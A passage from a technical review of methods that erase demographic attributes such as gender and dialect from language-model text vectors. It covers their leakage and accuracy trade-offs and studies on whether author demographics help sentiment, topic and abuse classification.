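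Before its main procedure, the strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. This removes differences like the one between ±1 and ±3. Fitting takes about eight minutes for 12,000 texts, and every new text requires a search for its neighbours among the stored vectors.

Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using vectors from the middle layer. They limited how far occupation accuracy could fall and, within that limit, looked for the round in which the attacker came closest to chance on gender. They report that MANCE++ reached chance on 3 of the 13 models when occupation accuracy could fall by up to one point, and on 12 when it could fall by up to five. Obliviator reached chance on none under either limit. The count of 3 may be too low, because the paper's results for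 individual models show at least four reaching chance with a loss of one point or less.

They also averaged over all 39 tests, which cover sycophancy and safety as well as gender. LEACE left 18 to 19 points of leakage. MANCE++ left 1.6 points under the strictest limit and practically none under the looser ones, counting only the tests in which it stayed within the limit. Obliviator's average is hard to interpret because one table lists it as within the limits in only 13 to 19 of the 39 tests, and another lists it as within them in all 39.

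There are stronger reasons for caution about the gender results. The attacker was a single small network trained for at most 200 steps. After MANCE++, its accuracy was typically 53.9%, exactly the share of the larger group, which a network can score by giving the same answer for everyone. The vectors may contain no information about gender, or the network may have failed to learn what they contain, as happened with the first attackers that Akbari and colleagues tried. Avitan and colleagues also picked the best of up to 60 rounds using the same 2,400 test biographies they used to report the results. With a test set of that size, a single accuracy has a margin of error of nearly ±2 points, which is larger than the one-point limit.

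To check whether staying near natural vectors matters, they ran a version that followed the full gradient. It left 6 to 10 points of leakage on average over the three attributes, and in many tests it never came within the limit on task accuracy. But this version also used one fixed λ for every text instead of adjusting the step to the neighbourhood, so the comparison supports the method as a whole more than the idea that staying near natural vectors matters.

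### What a set of attackers cannot prove

Researchers use attackers to test all these methods, and different attackers detect different amounts of leakage. After Simai and colleagues had erased dialect from the mention vectors, a neural network identified it 52.9% of the time, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. The nearest-neighbour method, one of the oldest classifiers in use, looks up the most similar stored vectors and takes a vote among their labels. It found more than twice as much leakage as the network, measured as accuracy above chance.

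They also tested for dependence without training a classifier. The test computes HSIC for a sample of vectors, shuffles the group labels 500 times, and checks whether the real value exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones. If vectors and dialect were independent, about one sample in 20 would exceed that threshold by chance. For the erased mention vectors, 0 of 20 samples exceeded it with 1,000 tweets per sample, 4 with 2,000, and 13 with 5,000. For the sentiment vectors, the counts were 0, 4 and 10. HSIC had fallen by a factor of more than 60 on both tasks, but the vectors still depended on dialect, and larger samples made the dependence easier to detect.

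The predictions of a classifier trained on the vectors can also expose a leak. If vectors are independent of gender, an occupation classifier that uses only them must assign women and men to each occupation at the same rate. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the difference in rates for each of 28 occupations and added them up. The total was 0.57 before erasure and 0.29 with LEOPARD at 50 dimensions, where their attackers predicted gender within a point of chance. On balanced data, someone who sees only the predicted occupation and guesses the gender that receives it more often is right with probability ½ + 0.29/4, or 57%. For Obliviator on BERT, Akbari and colleagues report an average difference of 0.0147 per occupation, which allows up to 60%. Either the erasure was incomplete when they measured this, or their attackers had missed something.

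Even small leaks add up over many texts. The nearest-neighbour classifier was correct on 57.3% of single tweets. If an attacker with that accuracy took a majority vote over 100 tweets by one author, and its errors were independent across tweets, the vote would be correct about 93% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real errors are partly shared, since an author who writes unusually for their group will mislead the attacker repeatedly.

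LEACE guarantees erasure against linear classifiers for the vectors used to fit it. No nonlinear method yet offers a comparable guarantee, and Akbari and colleagues describe finding a formula for nonlinear erasure that does as an open problem.

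## When is a loss unavoidable, and when is it the method's fault?

Most of the occupation accuracy that Obliviator lost on BERT's vectors was avoidable, since a newer autoencoder lost only 6.5 points. It is less clear whether those 6.5 points were also avoidable, because a better method might lose even less. A few mathematical results that hold for every possible method show that some loss is sometimes unavoidable. The minimum depends on how the attribute and the task are related in the data and on exactly what the developer wants to remove.

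### A minimum set by the data

If a method makes the vectors independent of the author's group, everything computed from them is independent of the group too, including the predictions. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out what this implies for a task with two labels, positive and negative. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose correct label is positive. Let p_A and p_B be the base rates of two groups, and err_A and err_B the shares of each group that a classifier gets wrong. If the predictions are independent of the group, then

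err_A + err_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

To prove this, let q be the share of group A that the classifier labels positive. Each mistake changes the number of positives by one, so q differs from p_A by at most err_A. Because the predictions are independent of the group, q is also the share of group B labeled positive, so it differs from p_B by at most err_B. The distance between p_A and p_B is at most the sum of these two differences, so it is at most err_A + err_B. The proof doesn't depend on the encoder or the erasure method, so a better algorithm can't avoid this limit.

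Suppose 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are positive. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least 60%, so if the groups are the same size, accuracy cannot exceed 70%. A classifier could reach this limit by labelling half of each group's tweets positive and getting 30% wrong in both groups. If it instead labelled 80% of each group's tweets positive, it might get every tweet by the first group right and 60% of the second group's wrong. If the second group wrote only a tenth of the tweets, overall accuracy would still be 94%, which would make that group's high error rate easy to miss.

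Elazar and Goldberg used tweets with this 80/20 split, and their unprotected classifier reached 79.5%. The test tweets must have been skewed like the training tweets, because accuracy was 12 points higher than on balanced data. Shao and colleagues found with DeepMoji that a stronger skew in training lowers accuracy on balanced test tweets. Removing dialect completely would therefore have lowered Elazar and Goldberg's accuracy by at least 9.5 points, to 70% or less. Adversarial training lowered it only to 76.8%. Every other setting that learned the task at all also scored above 70%, although the lowest, at 70.5%, was close enough to that limit for the difference to be chance.

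Accuracy alone can thus show that erasure was incomplete, without any attacker. Zhao and Gordon also give a version for predictions that still depend somewhat on the group. If q_A and q_B are the shares of each group that the classifier labels positive, then

err_A + err_B ≥ |p_A − p_B| − |q_A − q_B|.

At 76.8% accuracy, the error rates for the two dialects sum to 0.464, so the classifier must still have labelled tweets in one dialect positive at least 13.6 percentage points more often than tweets in the other.

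### What the lost accuracy was worth

Those 9.5 points may not reflect any understanding of the tweets, because someone who knew only each author's dialect could predict the label correctly 80% of the time on this data.

But the 70% limit applies even to a system that could label every tweet correctly. Correct labels would be positive for 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's, while independence requires the two rates to be equal. Whether the loss matters depends on why the base rates differ. Elazar and Goldberg created the difference by choosing which tweets to include, so a system that relied on it would do worse on other tweets. If two groups really do differ in how often they write positive tweets, a system must mislabel some tweets it could have labeled correctly to make its predictions independent of the group.

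The minimum is zero when the base rates are equal. For numerical predictions, *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) similarly proves that the two groups' average absolute errors sum to at least the difference between their average true values. If one group's reviews average 4.2 stars and another's 3.7, the average errors sum to at least half a star. This minimum is also zero when the target is independent of the attribute.

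The minimum is often well below the errors that a classifier makes anyway. Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on records from the 1994 US census, predicting whether people earned at least $50,000 a year while an adversary tried to detect their gender. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. The last column of the table is this difference minus the gap in predictions, as in the second formula.

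| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Gap in predictions | Minimum sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but narrowed the gap by only 0.004 more. The data can hardly account for this additional loss, since the minimum possible loss barely changed.

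The same reasoning suggests that base rates do not explain the losses on biographies. With more than two labels, the two groups' error rates sum to at least half the total difference in their label rates. Before erasure, the rates at which a classifier assigned women and men to the 28 occupations differed by 0.57 in total. If the true rates differ by about as much, the error rates sum to at least 0.285, and accuracy cannot exceed about 87%. BERT's vectors gave only 80% before erasure, so a method could in principle hide gender without lowering accuracy. However, the bound does not guarantee that a method can separate gender from occupation in those vectors.

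### How much information can survive

Zhao and Gordon's result concerns a single task, but there is also a limit on the total information an erased vector can retain. A vector that is independent of the attribute z can hold at most H(h | z) about the original vector h, by the same argument as for the autoencoder. A vector that holds more than this leaks at least the excess about z. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out when a method can reach the limit. The paper assumes a finite number of possible vectors, more of them than there are groups, and no vector that occurs in two groups. The original vector then always reveals the group, and perfect erasure has to remove only H(z), which is one bit for two equally large groups. For example, a vector that distinguishes between a million equally likely texts holds about 20 bits, so 19 of them could be kept.

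A method can reach the limit if the possible vectors in each group have the same list of probabilities. It pairs each vector in one group with an equally probable vector in the other, and gives both the same new vector. The new vector does not reveal the group, but anyone who knows the group can recover the original from it. If the probabilities don't match, the method assigns some of the new vectors at random. Erasure is still perfect, but less information survives.

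In tests on artificial vectors of three numbers, this method reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched and fell short of it when they did not. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute but lost much of the other information. The researchers also erased gender from GloVe and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. Their method leaked less than FaRM and KRaM, and a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors about as well from its output as from theirs. But with real vectors, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from a sample, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

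The information that survives may also be useless for the task. For example, suppose the two groups in the 80/20 tweets are equally large, and a vector records only the author's group and the tweet's sentiment.

| Tweet | Share of all tweets | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 40% | 1 |
| Group A, negative | 10% | 2 |
| Group B, positive | 10% | 2 |
| Group B, negative | 40% | 1 |

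The new vector is 1 for 80% of the tweets in each group, so it does not reveal the group. It holds 0.72 bits about the original, the most that any vector independent of the group can hold. But it records only whether the sentiment is usual for the author's group. Half the tweets with each value are positive, so the vector predicts sentiment no better than chance. Another method could keep the sentiment label but flip it for a random three eighths of group A's positive tweets and three eighths of group B's negative ones. This preserves only 0.24 bits, but the label is right for 70% of the tweets, the most possible under Zhao and Gordon's result.

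### Assuming that the rest is independent

The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues has no task labels and tries to preserve as much information as possible, so this example matters for it. Their guarantee assumes that each vector is a function of the attribute and some other content u, which the method aims to keep. It also assumes that the attribute and u are independent and can both be recovered from the vector. In the example, "usual for the author's group" meets these conditions as u, so the guarantee would hold, but it would apply to that content rather than to sentiment.

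Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealized. If the content worth keeping is correlated with the attribute, part of it reveals the attribute, and no method can preserve all of one while erasing the other. They used a simulation to find out what happens in that case. Three independent random numbers, u₀, u₁ and u₂, stood for the content. They sorted the cases into four equally large groups according to the score

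s = αu₀ + √(1 − α²) · ε,

where ε is random noise. At α = 0 the group has nothing to do with the content, and at α = 1 it depends only on u₀. A fixed, randomly generated network combined content and group into a vector of 16 numbers, which the autoencoder compressed to four.

At every value of α, a neural network trained on the codes identified the group at close to the chance level of 25% and recovered u₁ and u₂ almost perfectly. Only u₀ became gradually harder to recover as α increased, and most of the information about it survived up to α = 0.5. The decoder also became steadily worse at converting a vector to another group. Its mean squared error rose from 0.011 to 0.206, compared with about 1.5 for leaving the vector unchanged.

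So a method can confine the loss to the content that overlaps with the attribute, but the simulation doesn't show how much of a real text overlaps. It limited the overlap to one number out of three, whereas dialect affects spelling, grammar and word choice, and may correlate with topic. Nobody can observe u for a real tweet, so the same check is impossible for the autoencoder's results with BERT.

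### An example with two features

A small calculation shows how the overlap turns into a loss for linear methods. Code the attribute z and the task label y as −1 or +1, each equally common, with a correlation of r between them. Suppose that the vector has two numbers:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = y + noise.

The average of x₁ differs by 2 between the groups. The average of x₂ differs by 2r, because the task label is correlated with the attribute. A linear method must therefore delete the direction (1, r), which leaves the score x₂ − r·x₁. Up to scale, this is the only weighted sum of the two numbers with the same average in both groups, so no linear method that guards the attribute can keep anything more. Its covariance with the task label is

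Cov(x₂, y) − r · Cov(x₁, y) = 1 − r².

The table also gives the accuracy of predicting the task label from the sign of this score, assuming each number has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Using the sign of x₂ alone would give 97.7% accuracy in every row.

| Correlation r | Attribute and task label agree | Covariance left | Accuracy on equally skewed data | Accuracy on balanced data |
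|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.75 | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.64 | 80.2% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.19 | 58.1% | 77.8% |

An 80/20 split corresponds to r = 0.6. Accuracy on the skewed data is then 80.2%, well above the 70% limit for predictions that are independent of the group, because the predictions still depend partly on the group even when the averages are equal.

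On balanced data the attribute is useless as a shortcut, but accuracy is still below 97.7%. The method subtracts r·x₁ to cancel a correlation that the balanced data don't have, which pushes one group's scores down and the other's up. If the developer had fitted the method to balanced data, r would have been 0, and the method would have deleted x₁ and left x₂ intact. This loss is therefore avoidable when the correlation is an accident of the sample, even though it occurs with every linear method fitted to that sample.

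### When the classifier finds the wrong features

Someone who only wants a sentiment classifier to stop relying on dialect could delete x₁ and keep x₂, even when the two are correlated. The dialect would not be guarded, because an attacker could still guess it from the sentiment, but the classifier would use only sentiment. Kumar and colleagues define success in roughly this way. A method should delete the features that change when the attribute changes, without damaging the features that serve the task. They argue that INLP and adversarial training fail this standard because both locate the attribute with a classifier, which tends to use task features as well.

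One might expect a classifier to do this only when the attribute's own features are too weak. Kumar and colleagues proved that it also happens when those features are sufficient. Their conditions are these:

- The encoder is frozen, its vectors are centred on zero, and each vector divides cleanly into attribute features and task features.
- A linear classifier can identify the attribute perfectly from the attribute features alone.
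- Among the cases closest to that classifier's boundary, the task features also separate the groups.
- Training maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. Logistic regression ends up with the same boundary if it trains long enough on groups that a linear classifier can separate.

Under these conditions, the trained classifier always gives some weight to the task features. Suppose that group A has the vectors (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and group B has the same vectors with the signs reversed. The sign of the first number identifies the group, and the second number is the task feature. A classifier that uses only the first number has a margin of 1, while one that adds the two numbers has a margin of √2 (about 1.41). Both classify every vector correctly, but training produces the second because its margin is larger.

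INLP would then delete the direction (1, 1), which changes the second number from x₂ to (x₂ − x₁)/2. Two cases with the same task feature, (3, 1) from group A and (−3, 1) from group B, would now have second numbers of −1 and +2. A task classifier that uses only the sign of the second number would have given both cases the same label before the deletion, but would now label them differently by group. Kumar and colleagues proved that further rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can delete everything in the vector.

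Their experiments began with classifiers that had no bias to remove, so an ideal method would have left them unchanged. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts that all had the same value of the attribute, so that the task classifier could not learn to use it. They then ran INLP on data in which the attribute and the task label were correlated to varying degrees. Whenever the two were correlated, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in detecting contradictions between sentences, and to below 60% in detecting mentions in PAN16 and sentiment in the AAE and SAE tweets.

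They also built an artificial task in which the classifier had to detect number words and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. They could change the length and observe the effect directly. With 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Stopping as soon as accuracy fell, a natural precaution, would therefore have produced a classifier that relied more on sentence length than it did before INLP.

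These results are strong evidence against running INLP for many rounds on correlated data, but they probably overstate the loss of information. The task classifier stayed frozen in these tests, whereas INLP's developers refit it after the projection. A frozen classifier can fail because the projection moved the vectors, even if they still contain the information needed for the task.

The argument also applies less well to methods that compare group averages, such as SAL and LEACE. In the example with six vectors, the tilt comes entirely from the cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If those are rare, they hardly affect the averages, and a method based on averages would delete little besides the first number. SAL and LEACE do not train a classifier to find their directions, so they fall outside Kumar and colleagues' conjecture that every method based on such classifiers will fail in similar ways. They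 damage task features only to the extent that those features correlate with the attribute across the whole dataset.

### Telling the losses apart

The simplest check is to balance the test data so that every combination of group and task label is equally common. The attribute then doesn't help with the task, and Zhao and Gordon's minimum is zero. If the loss disappears, the model had lost only a shortcut. In Han and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy on balanced tweets. The data used to fit the erasure method should also be balanced, because fitting it to skewed data can damage the task features, as the two-feature example shows. A developer can balance the data by discarding some texts or by giving rarer combinations more weight. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting for future methods.

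If accuracy still falls, the next step is to run several methods on the same vectors and compare them at equal leakage, measured by the same attackers. The unavoidable loss can be no larger than the smallest loss among these methods. The comparison of INLP with R-LACE on biographies was a test of this kind, and it showed that nearly all of INLP's loss came from the method. Including a classifier trained on a single group, as Kumar and colleagues did, also helps. That classifier has no shortcut to lose, so a drop in its accuracy must have another cause.

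Repeating the experiment with a stronger encoder does not change the texts or labels, so any change in the loss must have another cause. The evidence so far is mixed on whether stronger encoders reduce the loss. The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues lost more occupation accuracy with DeepSeek's larger model than with BERT. It lost little with Llama, but the erasure was also weaker.

For dialect and sentiment, the results suggest that the loss is mostly the method's fault. On balanced tweets, adversarial training removed 16% of the accuracy above chance from Elazar and Goldberg's small network and 13% from BERT. Obliviator, applied to DeepMoji's vectors of balanced tweets, removed less than 4%, and its attackers predicted dialect with 55% accuracy, lower than in either earlier experiment. The encoders were different, so the change in method may not explain the whole improvement, and two-way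 sentiment labels based on emojis would miss many misreadings. Still, a loss that shrinks this much with another encoder and a newer method is poor evidence that a system has to represent an author's dialect to recognise sentiment.

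## Does knowing the author help a system read the text?

Erasure experiments remove information about the author and measure how much worse a system performs. Other researchers have done the reverse, giving a system the author's age, gender or community and measuring how much it improves. A large improvement would suggest that erasing the attribute harms interpretation. A small one is less informative, because the system may already have picked up the same information from the words.

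### Age and gender in online reviews

Groups of authors use some words differently. Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky found in 2013 that women were more likely to use the word *weakness* positively, and men negatively. A sentiment classifier that treats all authors alike can't take this into account.

Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, tested whether classification improves when demographic groups are treated separately. The data were reviews from the website Trustpilot in Danish, French, German, and British and American English. Hovy trained one set of word vectors on reviews by women, one on reviews by men and one on an equal mixture, all from the same amount of text, and did the same for authors under 35 and over 45. Each set of vectors was the input to a simple classifier. At test time, every review went to the classifier for its author's group, so the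 system needed that group as an input.

The three tasks were predicting a review's sentiment, as given by its star rating, predicting which of five product categories it was about, and predicting the author's age group with a gender-specific system or gender with an age-specific one. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five countries. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

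| Task | One classifier for everyone → separate classifiers by gender | One classifier for everyone → separate classifiers by age |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61.92 → 62.16 | 55.89 → 56.44 |
| Topic | 55.95 → 56.43 | 53.22 → 53.26 |
| The author's other attribute | 59.15 → 59.53 | 57.05 → 57.59 |

All six averages rose, but by only 0.04 to 0.55 points. Of the 30 comparisons for individual countries, eight showed a statistically significant improvement and one showed a significant decline. The decline was in German, where separating authors by age lowered the topic score from 56.91 to 55.41.

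Women most often reviewed pet suppliers and men computer shops, but Hovy used equal numbers of reviews by women and men in each category, so this difference doesn't explain the topic result for gender. The gain is evidence that groups use words differently, though it is small compared with the classifier's other problems. For example, the classifier had no way to handle negation, so it labelled the positive sentence "I will never order anywhere else again" as negative.

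*Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020) extended the idea to more attributes, building word vectors from an author's gender, age, location and religion. These vectors did better than general-purpose ones at language modelling and at predicting word associations. Both tasks involve guessing what a particular person would say, and knowing the person's group can help with that even if it doesn't help a system understand what they have already said.

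### How much of the gain survived

Hovy trained word vectors on fairly small collections of reviews. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022) also used the Trustpilot data, but with mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages. They trained it further on reviews to fill in missing words and predict the author's gender or age group at the same time. They then fine-tuned it to predict sentiment or topic.

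Such an encoder might improve just because it has seen more reviews, so Hung and colleagues trained another copy on the same reviews without the demographic labels. They also repeated the experiment with single-language BERT models, which had less to gain from extra training in their language. The table gives average F1 scores on test sets with equal numbers of authors from both groups.

| Encoder and attribute | Task | No extra training | Reviews only | Reviews and attribute |
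|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, gender | Sentiment | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual, gender | Topic | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Multilingual, age | Sentiment | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Multilingual, age | Topic | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Single-language, gender | Sentiment | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Single-language, gender | Topic | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Single-language, age | Sentiment | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
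| Single-language, age | Topic | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |

The largest gain with mBERT was 1.6 points, on sentiment with gender labels. Training on reviews without labels produced 1.0 point of that gain, so the demographic information added only 0.6. With single-language encoders, gender labels added 0.5 points for sentiment and 0.2 for topic, neither statistically significant, and age labels lowered both scores. Hung and colleagues conclude that most of the original improvement came from additional training on the languages and the style of reviews. Training on labelled social media posts or blogs instead of reviews lowered the English scores by 0.4 to 1.0 points on average, which fits this explanation.

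The result for gender is not quite zero. In a regression across all their experiments, gender-based training still had a general benefit, while age-based training had none. The study also doesn't repeat Hovy's comparison exactly, because its encoders learned about the groups in training but did not receive the author's group at test time. On one of the two sets of reviews for predicting the author's age, mBERT scored 62.5 after training on reviews alone and no more than 60.5 after training with the age labels. The method may therefore have failed to teach the encoder how age groups write, in which case the experiment can't show whether that knowledge would have helped.

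### When the same words depend on who wrote them

The best case for telling a system about the author is a *reclaimed slur*, an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves to express pride or belonging. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) turned tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted various LGBTQ+ slurs into each. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged every post twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author did not. They found 15.5% of the posts harmful when the author was assumed to be in the group, and 82.4% when the author was assumed to be outside it.

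The words were identical in both conditions, so no system could get both answers right from the text alone. But part of this gap comes from the annotators' instructions. The definition of harm lists nine kinds of attack that count only if an outsider makes them, such as using a slur pejoratively, and two that count regardless of who the author is, so the annotators were deciding who may say something as well as what it means.

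Dorn and colleagues then gave the same definition to language models that are now long out of date, with and without a sentence stating whether the author belonged to the group. When told that the author was an outsider, GPT-3.5 caught 80% of the harmful posts instead of 64%, and LLaMA 2 caught 80% instead of 54%, but Mistral dropped from 32% to 20%. When LLaMA 2 was told that the author belonged to the group, the annotators agreed with only 18% of its warnings, compared with 19% without that information. Adding four worked examples that explained how the author's identity affects the answer raised this to 40%. Dorn and colleagues did not test examples without the author's identity, so some of the improvement may come from the examples alone.

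The models also missed evidence about the author in the text. One template includes the words "some of us are actually really dumb", where *us* places the author in the group. When GPT-3.5 received no further information, about 19 in 20 of its warnings on posts that clearly implied an author from the group were false alarms.

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in social media posts. Teams first used the post alone and then, for Italian and Spanish, added the author's profile biography, a kind of information that platforms have. Of the 24 systems that ran both ways, including the organisers' baselines, 15 did worse with the biography and nine did better, although the organisers had expected it to help. The largest gain in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 and the largest drop was 0.15. The best score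 rose from 0.898 to 0.902 in Italian and fell from 0.778 to 0.738 in Spanish.

Some teams blamed uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". Better summaries of the biographies might not have helped more, though. One team, AIWizards, tried something similar by training a separate model to estimate whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, but still scored below the baseline in both languages.

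The wording of the posts often made the biography unnecessary. One Italian slur for gay men is sometimes respelled with two letters swapped. In the test data, authors always used the respelled form in a reclaimed sense, but used the ordinary masculine form that way in 43 of 148 cases. A system that has learned this convention can recognise a reclaimed use without knowing anything else about the author. But it may have learned only to spot the spelling, which would fail once outsiders adopted it.

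### Describing the reader instead of the author

Many recent experiments with language models put demographics in the prompt, but usually those of the person judging the text, not its author. The aim is to predict how offensive or polite a given reader will find a text. These studies show what a demographic label adds to a model's judgement, but they can't show whether it helps the model understand an author better.

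The results conflict. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.74 on hate speech for women with its best demographic representation, compared with 0.61 for a model trained on several tasks. For men the scores were 0.71 and 0.60. *Gen-Z* (2023) found improvements on two tasks, mainly from the gender of the person addressed and the age of the annotator. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned large language models with readers' gender, age, race and education and found no significant improvement. Training on each person's earlier ratings helped much more. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes to a prompt can reduce agreement with people.

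Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, offer one explanation for such mixed averages. They asked 23 openly available models to rate intimacy, offensiveness and politeness on five-point scales, then compared the probabilities each model gave the five answers with the spread of ratings from real groups of readers. Without demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated readers. Adding a demographic profile moved them towards majority groups' ratings and away from minority groups', most strongly for offensiveness. Averaged over all groups, the effect on models trained to follow instructions looked close to zero.

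One of their examples is a comment about men who try to tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Four people are too few to establish what women think, but their ratings show a disagreement that the model nearly left out by answering as a single typical woman.

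### When dialect counts as evidence of abuse

Automated abuse detection is the clearest example of a system that reads text worse because it relies on dialect. Abuse classifiers can treat African-American English (AAE) itself as a sign of hostility. A standard classifier flagged one tweet as abusive when its author was saying they were hungry and wanted to wash. The tweet includes the words "dirty as hell bruh, need dat shower and dem calories".

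The problem starts with the training labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) draws on a finding by Sap and colleagues (2019) that annotators are more likely to label a tweet as abusive if it is in AAE. They were less likely to do so when told the author's likely dialect and race. Knowing about the author therefore helped people interpret the tweets, probably because it prompted them to read the tweets as AAE. Classifiers trained on the original labels learn the bias, and Sap and colleagues found that they could flag up to 46% of harmless AAE tweets.

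Xia and colleagues used adversarial training to make an abuse classifier rely less on dialect. They first trained a small recurrent network on the abuse labels alone, then added an adversary for AAE. They ran this separately on two collections:

- DWMW17 has 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither.
- FDCL18 has 100,000 tweets, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

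Neither collection records dialect, so the researchers inferred it with the same model that labelled the DIAL tweets. They also tested on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE collection, assuming all were harmless because abuse is rare on Twitter. The table compares the ordinary classifier with the adversarially trained one.

| Measure | Trained on FDCL18 | Trained on DWMW17 |
|---|---|---|
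| Accuracy | 81.2% → 80.3% | 91.9% → 90.7% |
| F1 score, averaged over labels | 66.2 → 66.8 | 75.2 → 76.1 |
| Harmless AAE tweets in the same collection, flagged as offensive or abusive | 20.9% → 17.7% | 38.3% → 42.6% |
| The same tweets, flagged as hate speech | 3.2% → 2.6% | 0.7% → 2.1% |
| Blodgett and colleagues' tweets, flagged as offensive or abusive | 16.4% → 14.3% | 23.7% → 24.3% |
| The same tweets, flagged as hate speech | 5.0% → 4.5% | 0.3% → 0.8% |

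On FDCL18, false alarms fell on every measure and the task scores hardly changed. The success was modest, since the classifier still flagged about one harmless AAE tweet in six as offensive or abusive. Xia and colleagues don't report false alarms for other tweets, so it is unclear whether the method narrowed the gap between dialects or made the classifier flag fewer tweets from everyone.

With DWMW17, every false-alarm rate rose. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in its test set as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones, so a few tweets could account for much of the increase from 38.3% to 42.6%. The small sample doesn't explain why the share flagged as hate speech tripled on the other 20,000 tweets. A more likely reason is that the training data were equally lopsided, which left the encoder almost no examples of harmless AAE to learn from. In FDCL18,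 71% of AAE tweets were labelled toxic, so the encoder had more harmless examples.

Most of the dialect information probably stayed in the vectors, since the adversary's accuracy fell by only two to ten points. After six to eight passes through the data, abuse-detection accuracy also dropped sharply. The false alarms on FDCL18 therefore fell even though the dialect information was far from fully erased. With labels this biased, some of the lost accuracy may be an improvement, because the classifier is marked wrong whenever it correctly passes a harmless tweet that an annotator had labeled abusive.

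### Label, language variety and stereotype

These experiments mix up three kinds of information. A *demographic label* describes the author, for example as Black or over 45. A *language variety*, such as AAE, is the grammar, spelling and vocabulary in which the text is written. A *stereotype* is an assumption about members of a group, such as that people who write AAE are hostile.

Interpreting a text requires knowledge of its language variety. A system has to handle the AAE use of *be* correctly to interpret *he be late* as meaning that he is regularly late. It doesn't need the author's race for this, because the sentence means the same thing when a white author writes it in AAE, and a Black author's text in Standard American English needs no special treatment. The sentence also shows which variety it belongs to. Demographic labels may have added so little for Hovy and for Hung and colleagues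 partly because the words already contained most of the useful information about the group.

Instructions can't easily replace knowledge of a language variety and how its speakers talk to one another. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared language models and moderation systems with annotators from the relevant communities on 300 posts containing slurs. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models, including GPT-4o, but made Llama 3 less accurate. The models repeated words from the definitions in their explanations, whichever answer they gave.

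A demographic label is useful when the words are ambiguous, as in some posts with slurs. Even then, the relevant fact is whether the author belongs to the group that the slur insults, and the rest of the post may reveal that. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a hate speech classifier that models readers' perspectives. The classifier first trains on the text alone, then freezes that part and learns demographic corrections mainly for comments where the text is weak evidence.

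No result here suggests that interpretation needs stereotypes. Stereotypes can raise a score when the test data share the same pattern. For example, a classifier that treats AAE as a sign of abuse would score well on DWMW17's labels. But they fail for people who don't fit the pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading language models on a case that contradicts age stereotypes, and the models confidently attributed the answers to the wrong authors. It also describes an audit by Wyss and Overdorf (2025) of systems that identify who wrote a social media post. The audit found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates, but when the true author was removed, the systems tended to choose someone from that author's demographic group.

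Erasure methods remove whatever predicts the attribute in the training data, regardless of which of these three kinds of information it is. Researchers also can't use the DIAL tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's work to separate an author's race from the language variety, because the tweets' labels are based partly on their wording. To separate the two, researchers would need texts by people who state their own race and write in more than one variety, along with questions about what each text means.

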